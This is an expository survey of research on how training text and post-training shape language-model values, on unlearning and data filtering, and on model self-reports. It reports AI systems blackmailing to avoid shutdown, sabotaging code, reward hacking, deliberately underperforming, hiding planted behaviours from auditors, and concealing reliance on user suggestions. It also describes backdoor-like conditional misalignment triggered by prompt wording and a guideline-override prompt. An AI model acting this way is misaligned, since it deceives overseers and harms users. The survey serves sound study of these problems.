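Developers can use the same method for values that have little to do with AI safety. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals because ordinary alignment training rarely covers it. They generated about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, claiming that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as something competent institutions do, rather than telling the reader to care about animals.

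The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on questions and compassionate answers about animals. They tested both with 26 open questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife, and had another language model grade the replies. The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison is uneven, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million.

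Most of the advantage disappeared with further training on unrelated instructions. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to distinguish. The benefit of using documents therefore did not survive later fine-tuning, although the paper's list of contributions includes the claim that the gains do. The animal model also showed more compassion for humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, and still did after further training.

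Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that this fading conflicts with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that had already had post-training. Order can't be the full explanation, because in another of their experiments, which started from a base model, ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the model's compassion. The amount of text may matter more, since even the late examples in Tice and colleagues' study came to 500 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

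The same experiment supports the idea that models associate behaviour with a character. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants raised the scores more than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes training a model from the first token to follow a constitution, a written set of principles for its conduct. The model more often chose answers that complied with the constitution, and its priorities also changed in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted.

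### Larger models and longer tasks

In March 2026, OpenAI took up the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment and the experiments above in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, testing the idea on its own models. According to a later summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once the models were trained to reason, and midtraining brought no clear improvement in more realistic conversations or in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions.

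In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, attributes this behaviour mainly to a gap in post-training, because nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was chat without tool use. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, misaligned behaviour in agentic tests fell only slightly.

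Baines and colleagues report that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in agentic tests unlike the training examples, and that the gains could survive reinforcement learning. This is the closest to a successful replication on a commercial model, though the study used documents about chosen principles rather than the web's existing stories about AI.

*Model Spec Midtraining*, which also involved Anthropic researchers, describes a related method in which a model trains on documents that explain how it should behave and why before it is fine-tuned. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the explanations in the documents. Anthropic reports that adding 41 million tokens of such documents reduced misaligned behaviour in agentic tests more than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

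The wider problem remains unsolved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in test scenarios.

### How little it takes to override the documents

Baines and colleagues looked for the conditions under which midtraining fails, using models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter, under which each voyage goes to a qualified crew that has had few voyages that year. Another set described dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew.

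The largest model was trained on 190 million tokens from one set of documents or the other, then on 8,192 practice examples in which the crew that fit the charter was also the cheapest. The examples therefore could not show whether to choose by charter or by price, and each version of the model interpreted them according to the documents it had been trained on. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the version trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

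The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The effect of midtraining also carried over only weakly to rules that the practice examples left out. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the charter. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions.

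Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, training on the charter documents raised adherence to the charter by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning. Versions that reasoned in writing before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

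The dispatch world is artificial, and the team ran most versions only once. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading companies have better methods than the published ones. Still, their results suggest a way to reconcile the conflicting studies. Text about AI has the most influence where later training leaves a question open, as the post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment largely did for deception and power-seeking, and little influence where even a few later examples teach the opposite.

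Documents can also fail to override associations the model already has. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents to midtraining that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to reward hack would not become misaligned in other ways. The model did describe reward hacking more favourably, but it still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning had taught it to exploit flawed tasks. A developer who checked only what the model said about reward hacking would have thought the documents had worked. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that the behaviour was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association fairly predictably but struggle to replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

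## What later training changes and what it leaves

Post-training also has to work on associations a model already has. Its methods provide different kinds of signal, and each kind changes some inherited tendencies more effectively than others.

### What each method adjusts

Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning adjust the model's weights without editing any norm directly. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example answer, including any opinions, whether or not the developer meant to teach them. The loss covers only the example prompts. Behaviour on other prompts changes only because the same weights produce all the model's answers, and the objective does not specify by how much.

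In preference optimisation, the signal is a comparison between two answers. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this loss:

L = −log σ(β log [p(better) / p₀(better)] − β log [p(worse) / p₀(worse)])

Here p₀ is the probability under the model before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss depends on the contrast between the answers. If both answers tell a guest to wait for the host but one is more polite, training mostly teaches politeness.

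In reinforcement learning, the signal is a score for an answer that the model wrote itself. Developers often subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution to that problem has a known form:

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × e^(score/β)

Suppose the starting model tells guests "wait" 10% of the time and "eat" 90% of the time, and "wait" scores one point higher. If β is 0.5, the odds of "wait" grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. If β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the model almost always says "wait". If two answers score the same, their relative odds stay unchanged.

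Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model happens to write. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and compares their scores. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain an example, so training can seldom discourage the misbehaviour.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the opinions of four base models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and with 3 to 8 billion weights, through post-training. At regular points during training, each model answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The paper defines a model's "value" on a topic as the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked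 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

Supervised fine-tuning changed opinions early and sometimes by a lot. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of logged conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. These changes match the data. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions on immigration.

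Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference methods with two popular datasets and reported little further change. They attribute this to the data, in which the better and worse answers usually took the same stance and differed in length or tone. To test this explanation, they generated 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer on an issue. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when they marked the supportive answers as better, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when they marked the opposing answers as better. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method with a penalty like the one above, moved support by no more than 2 points in either direction.

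The changes with the popular datasets were sometimes large. One method, SimPO, raised support by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change, both more than the 15 points from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Supervised fine-tuning was probably still the stronger influence overall, and newer evidence from commercial models supports this. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave only supervised fine-tuning to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the results on safety tests were very close to those of the finished products.

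### Questions the training data left out

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, make a kind of comparison that *Value Drifts* does not, between topics that the training data covered and topics it left out. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied memorised books.) They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. There were 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

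The team divided the questions for each attribute into two sets and used only one for training, with 25 rewordings of each question. The training answers came from one group's majority in anything from 0% to 100% of cases, in steps of 10 points. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights then went through supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order. The researchers measured each model's leaning with a ratio:

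agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

If 70% of the answers in the data came from group 1, a model that copied the data exactly would score 0.7. On the covered questions, every sequence of methods tended to exaggerate the majority, producing a score further from 0.5 than the split in the data. The exaggeration remained when the team used the models' full probabilities, so counting only the most probable answer did not cause it. It was weakest when GRPO came last, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

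On the questions left out of training, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but less far. Most of the shift came as one group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and a larger majority added little. Training on some questions can therefore change a model's opinions on others, but only partly. The omitted questions came from the same surveys as the training questions, so the experiment does not show what happens in very different situations, such as a long task with tools.

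The methods also differed in how well they removed a leaning from an earlier stage. Liu, Xu and colleagues prepared eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought all of them to about 0.5. DPO on balanced answers left them close to where they started, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. In sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers worked for some models, probably because a model that always picks one option never produces the other for training to reward.

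Even when later training reversed a leaning, the earlier one still affected how the model responded to further training. The team took models that now leaned Democratic and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. In the three-stage sequences, this flipped 83% of the Democratic answers if the model had leaned Republican after its first stage, and 28% if it had leaned Democratic all along. With two stages the difference was much smaller, 37% against 26%. A test of current opinions would not distinguish these models. However, the first leaning came from fine-tuning, so this is only indirect evidence about opinions from pretraining.

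### The claim that models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. They derive this from compression. Training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text, because more probable text takes fewer bits to encode. A model with a limited number of weights cannot compress everything perfectly, and it gains most by compressing the largest dataset well, which is the pretraining text.

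They then imagine a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller new one together. As the new dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two, and their theorem says that the loss of fit is inversely proportional to size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same constant for both datasets

Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 130 times as large as its post-training text. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a small amount of new training would damage the model's fit to the post-training text about 130 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, because the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

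The theorem treats the three datasets as a single dataset, but developers train on them in order, and recent text can have much more influence than its size suggests. Tice and colleagues found that examples added late in training had a larger effect than ten times as many spread throughout. If only the amount of text mattered, post-training would barely change a model. The proof also assumes that the text follows a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues say this still needs empirical study.

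In their first experiment, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training on them would give a lower loss even without any pull towards pretraining.

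The second experiment first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the safe or positive examples started with higher scores, which fell faster at first, then more slowly, and ended lower. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Part of this steep drop can be explained without a spring-like effect, since the loss produces the largest updates on answers to which the model assigns low probability. The lower final scores are harder to explain that way.

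Ji and colleagues did not track elasticity through all of pretraining and alignment because of the cost, and their second experiment used training data that directly taught the bad behaviour. A stricter test would use harmless data on unrelated subjects. When Tice and colleagues did this, their models barely changed. It is therefore well established that a little opposing data can undo a lot of alignment training, but much less certain that models return to their pretrained behaviour by default.

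### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

Sometimes old behaviour returns without any further training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. In one dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

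The team got larger effects with code. Training a model to write insecure code without warning the user often causes emergent misalignment, as training on bad medical advice did in Tice and colleagues' models. Mixing in ordinary helpful conversations seemed to prevent this: even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the team asked for answers as Python strings, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%, and they were still 22.3% and 31.2% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

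Training on the helpful conversations afterwards, instead of mixing them in, did not solve the problem either. Even after 10,000 helpful examples, the models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. This is probably because no example requires a model to behave well around code, so it can lower its loss on both the insecure code and the conversations by behaving badly around code and well in conversation.

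Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. Jose and Stastny had used a similar method to prevent broader misalignment during reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, inoculation prompting worked on standard tests, but prompts with similar wording could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. The return of misalignment was smaller when models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies use the technique.

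All these methods still reduced misalignment, and the researchers had planted the bad behaviour during fine-tuning. The closest example of behaviour inherited from pretraining is probably the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, which training with human feedback left largely unchanged.

### Evidence that post-training goes deeper

Post-training can also change a model well beyond the tasks it was meant to teach. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions by measuring how much probability each model gave to people's actual responses in hundreds of psychological experiments. The data covered 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses.

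The base model predicted people better than the versions trained to follow instructions or to reason in almost every comparison across Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for the instruction-trained models and 0.14 for the reasoning models. These gaps are small, but in the Qwen family they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference.

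Binz and colleagues found that models' most probable answer matched people's less often after post-training. Post-trained models also tend to concentrate probability on fewer answers, which would make them worse at predicting varied human behaviour, but that alone would not change which answer is most probable. The gap between models before and after post-training was largest in language and reasoning tasks. In reasoning, people make systematic errors that developers train models to avoid. Post-training can also move a model towards human behaviour: fine-tuning a model on human responses improved its predictions of people in new experiments by 0.28 standard deviations.

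*Value Drifts* and the Gemini results are more direct evidence that post-training dominates than errors in a reasoning task, which are not norms. Both fit the findings on persistence. Supervised fine-tuning largely determines a model's stance where its examples express one, while older tendencies survive where the examples express none or a prompt resembles an earlier context. Even large changes can build on what a model learned in pretraining, since Yu and colleagues found that base models already distinguish between moral concerns.

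### Filtering before training and unlearning afterwards

Post-training may leave unwanted material in the weights. A developer can try to keep that material out by filtering the training text beforehand, or try to remove it later by unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge or abilities.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training text to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subject and about as well on general tests.

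The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. One of the safeguards they compared, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

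Unlearning is much less durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test by Deeb and Roger in which researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and then ask about the rest. If the facts are independent, the retraining cannot have taught the others, so any that return must still have been in the weights. With leading unlearning methods, more than 88% of the knowledge returned.

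*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares filtering with a common unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts the activations a model produces on the unwanted subject. The table adds results from O'Brien and colleagues and from a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

| Removal method | Later fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, in the survey | 10 unrelated examples | Most of the dangerous ability returned |
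| RMU, in *Beyond Data Filtering* | 13 million tokens on the removed subject | Matched an unfiltered model |
| Strict filtering, in *Beyond Data Filtering* | 92 million tokens on the removed subject | Matched an unfiltered model |
| Filtering, in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million tokens on the removed subject | Still resisted |

Only the two middle rows come from the same experiment. They suggest that the effects of filtering last about seven times as long as those of unlearning, but not forever. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training, although good text on a dangerous subject may be hard to obtain. Their filtered models could also answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

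Filtering can be more precise than deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Precision matters because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an earlier model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English pages. For the largest model, token filtering multiplied the computing power needed to learn to predict medical text by about 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model.

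Medical facts are easier to filter out than norms, however. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose training data another team had filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding text from the forum 4chan made base models more toxic but also easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards, perhaps because a model needs to recognise toxic language to avoid it.

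That explanation is still speculative, and filtering does sometimes change tendencies. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, it reduced bias in small models. But advice to wait for the host appears throughout novels, etiquette pages and family stories, so a filter that removed all of it would also remove a lot of other text.

The same difficulty arises in post-training, where the datasets are far smaller. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens was less reliable than other methods against broad traits. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include negative emotion and blackmail in a contrived test.

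One possible reason is that a text can pass on a tendency without expressing it. Liu, Xu and colleagues had models with known political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, one of them in school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination, the smaller models shifted towards the leanings of the model that wrote the answers, although none of the questions asked for an opinion. The researchers advise developers to test both models for leanings instead of assuming such data are neutral.

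## What a model can report about its own training

Suppose an assistant tells a user that guests must wait for the host, and she asks why. She might want to know which texts it learned the rule from, whether it generally favors custom, or whether it took this answer from an etiquette guide she had pasted into the prompt. A fluent model will answer any of these questions, but how much she should trust the answer depends on which one she meant.

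### Where a model learned to deny being conscious

Checking a model's account of what it learned from a text requires having the text. Šekrst had the training text for two families of small models and used it to trace what they say about their own consciousness. She recorded their statements at many points in training and counted how often the same phrases appeared in the training text, rather than asking the models for their sources.

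The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a corpus that predates most chatbot transcripts. OLMo 2's training text is newer and includes some chatbot transcripts. Šekrst tested 34 copies of a Pythia model and 32 of an OLMo 2 base model, saved at different points in pretraining, and then three versions of OLMo 2 from successive stages of post-training. Her fixed set of forty test items yielded about 90,000 continuations.

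The table shows how often three phrases occur per billion tokens. Dolma stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, which is similar but not identical.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The last column covers both the better and the worse answer in each pair, so it does not show that the developers preferred the phrase.

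OLMo 2 did not pick up the denials from the web, although Šekrst had expected it to. She gave the models the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, "access" had 96% of the six words' combined probability and "feelings" had 0.1%. This fits ordinary English, where people say "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings". Supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens then raised "feelings" to 25%.

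The base model could write lines for an AI character before fine-tuning made that character the default speaker. Saved copies of the base model produced 765 first-person statements as an AI, 74% of them in response to prompts to continue a story about a chatbot.

What the finished assistant said about itself depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked "Are you conscious?", it answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. When asked for a diary entry about its day, it described a human day in 24 of 25, with riverside walks and birdsong. Removing the hidden markers that chat software puts around each turn raised the share of yes answers to ten questions, mostly about inner life, from 8% to 32%.

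### When a statement counts as evidence

Šekrst sets two conditions that a statement must meet to count as evidence of what it reports. Under the reference condition, the word "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement. A base model that answers as a human interviewee fails this condition. Under the causation condition, the reported state must have helped produce the statement. A person who says that it is raining gives a listener evidence because the rain is part of why she said it, whereas a recording of the same sentence gives no evidence about today's weather, even if it happens to be right.

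Post-training gives no reason to think that an assistant's denials of feelings meet the causation condition. The people who rank answers compare two texts and cannot observe any internal state of the model. If the model did have feelings, nothing in the process would detect that its denials were false, and it would deny having feelings just as often.

The same reasoning applies to a model's claims to have feelings. In 2022, a Google engineer published conversations in which the company's LaMDA model generated statements that it was afraid of being switched off, and many people now treat the episode as a warning against gullibility. If Šekrst is right, it is just as gullible to cite an assistant's trained denial as proof that it feels nothing.

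Šekrst accepts that learned wording does not by itself disqualify a report, since people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. But for human reports, she says, researchers have independent evidence that they vary with the state they describe, for instance with the strength of a stimulus. Nobody has shown this for the denials she studied. She therefore concludes that the models have not met the causation condition, which leaves open that some model could. Her models had at most 1.4 billion weights and might lack an ability that larger ones have.

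These conditions apply equally to statements about training text, although she did not test any. Suppose an assistant says that it learned its table manners from etiquette books. A model trained on forum posts that give the same advice, with no etiquette books in its corpus, would probably tell guests the same thing. It might well name etiquette books as its source too, because people often say that manners come from them. The statement is evidence about the corpus only if the stated source changes when the real source does. Researchers could test this by training a model on each corpus and asking both models the same question.

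### Describing a habit that nobody described

Models do better at describing how they behave. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models could describe tendencies they had acquired in fine-tuning, even though the training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the tests on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. One model learned to prefer risky gambles to safe ones, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it leads a person to say a secret word without using the word itself.

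The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows how often each model's answers matched what it had learned. An adapter is a small set of added numbers that alters a model's behaviour without changing its original weights.

| Behaviour | Large adapter, all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% |
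| Game, secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Game, secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% |

Some of these questions are easy to guess. A model choosing at random between "secure" and "insecure" is right half the time, so the results for gambles and code are less impressive than they look. The game is a harder test because one of its questions offered ten possible words.

The smallest adapter gives a clue to how self-description works. If a layer normally turns an input x into Wx, the adapted layer produces

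Wx + c(a·x)b

Here c is a constant, and a and b are lists of numbers that training sets. The product a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction, b. With this adapter, models described their gambling and their code as well as they did with the large one. Adding the same amount of a fixed direction to every input worked about as well.

A model may describe a habit without observing it. Training could produce a single direction in the model's activations that makes it more likely both to choose risky gambles and to use the word "risk" when asked about its preferences. If this explanation is right, it also accounts for why the model doesn't report the examples that produced the direction, since the direction contains no list of them.

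The directions for gambling and code had little in common, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Applying either direction to questions about the other subject produced matching self-descriptions in only 10% to 22% of answers. The models seem to have acquired each self-description separately, without any general ability to examine themselves.

### Self-knowledge and family resemblance

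*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests that the self-descriptions Betley and colleagues found could come from pretraining text that already connects insecure code with reports of writing dangerous code. An outsider who knew the fine-tuning examples could make the same connection, so a correct self-description does not prove introspection. Introspection would require a model to know something about itself that a very similar model could not work out.

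Song and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave:

direct preference = log p(sentence 1) − log p(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. If the model's answers depend on its own internal state, they should match its direct preferences better than they match those of a closely related model, such as one trained the same way from different random starting weights.

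The team tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, focusing on 294 pairs where the models disagreed often enough to allow a comparison. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own direct preferences no better than this similarity would predict. Tests on choosing the next word gave the same result. The models judged grammar well by both methods, so misunderstanding the question cannot explain the result.

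An earlier study by Felix Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own answers predicted them better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts. Song and colleagues think that differences between the models could explain this. Their own negative result is also limited, because it concerns knowledge of language rather than habits of conduct and excludes most commercial models, whose developers do not disclose the probabilities the test requires. But it shows why a model's correct self-description needs to be compared with a closely related model's guess.

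### Teaching a model to describe itself

Researchers can also train models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to give each a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when a user asks for help with spelling. They then trained a single adapter across these copies so that each would state its own behaviour when a user asked about unusual habits.

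The team tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as quietly promoting Russia's interests, and had trained not to confess. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses for each model, so a single answer would be less reliable than these figures suggest.

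The adapter also sometimes makes models report behaviour they don't have. When the team applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33% of their answers mentioned doing so, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that don't underperform deliberately.

Models reported a behaviour less often if it was present before the adapter was trained. The team tested two behaviours that models never reported when asked directly. When fine-tuning added the behaviours after the adapter's training, models with the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already in the starting model, and therefore in every copy the adapter learned from, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A moral view from pretraining would also be in every copy, so a model with this kind of adapter would probably report it less reliably than one added later.

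Larger models may do better. In the Qwen3 family, the adapter's success rate on new examples of familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 38% in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77% in the one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, models of every size stayed below 10%.

### Memory or the document in the prompt

A question about the source of the latest answer is easier for a model in one respect, because the model still has numbers it computed while answering. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for every token in a cache and uses them to process later tokens. The numbers for a token depend on the text before it, so the same question produces different numbers after a relevant document than after an irrelevant one.

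*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses the cache to study how four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, name the source of an answer. In a typical test, a model received a question about the capital of France, a document with the false sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo", and instructions to prefer a relevant document to its own knowledge. It answered "Tokyo" and named the document as its source. When the document was about the capital of Canada instead, the model answered "Paris" and named its own knowledge as the source.

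In some runs, the researchers removed or replaced the document in the cache after the model had answered, then asked where the answer had come from. None of the four models' reports changed, even though the models could quote the replacement document. The models were therefore not rereading the document to identify the source.

The researchers next took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from one run into the other, without changing the document. Every report changed to match the run the numbers came from.

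In the two smaller models, the researchers also measured the average difference between the stored numbers after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. Shifting the numbers by three times that difference in the appropriate direction changed at least 98.9% of reports, while random shifts of the same size changed at most 1.1%. A similar shift while the model was answering also made it use a different source than instructed in 51% to 85% of cases.

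These experiments come close to meeting Šekrst's causation condition. The researchers identified an internal state without using the model's reports, then changed that state while keeping the words the same, which changed the report. But they used only one wording of the question and counted only runs in which the model initially gave the expected answer and report.

It is also unclear what the state records. When the document correctly gave Paris as the capital, the models named the document as their source, although the researchers had checked that the models could answer "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the stored numbers may reflect the answer's presence in the document, the model's use of it, or both.

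### Whether the information changed the answer

The standard in *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) is that a model should credit a piece of information only if its answer depends on it. The researchers asked models questions together with a user's suggested answer, then repeated each question four times without the suggestion. They classed a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four repeats. It was non-influential if the model rejected it or gave that answer in at least three repeats. They left out the remaining cases.

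Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information on which the answer depended. The score combines two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model scores 0.5 if it always credits the suggestion or if it never does. Across 1,708 questions, all eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows four of these scores.

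| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models hid their dependence on the user. GPT-5 mini credited the user almost regardless of whether the suggestion had mattered.

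Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final line so that it gave the correct source. The balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on new trivia questions. Some of this gain is easy to get, because a model that adopts a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. On only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, the score still rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

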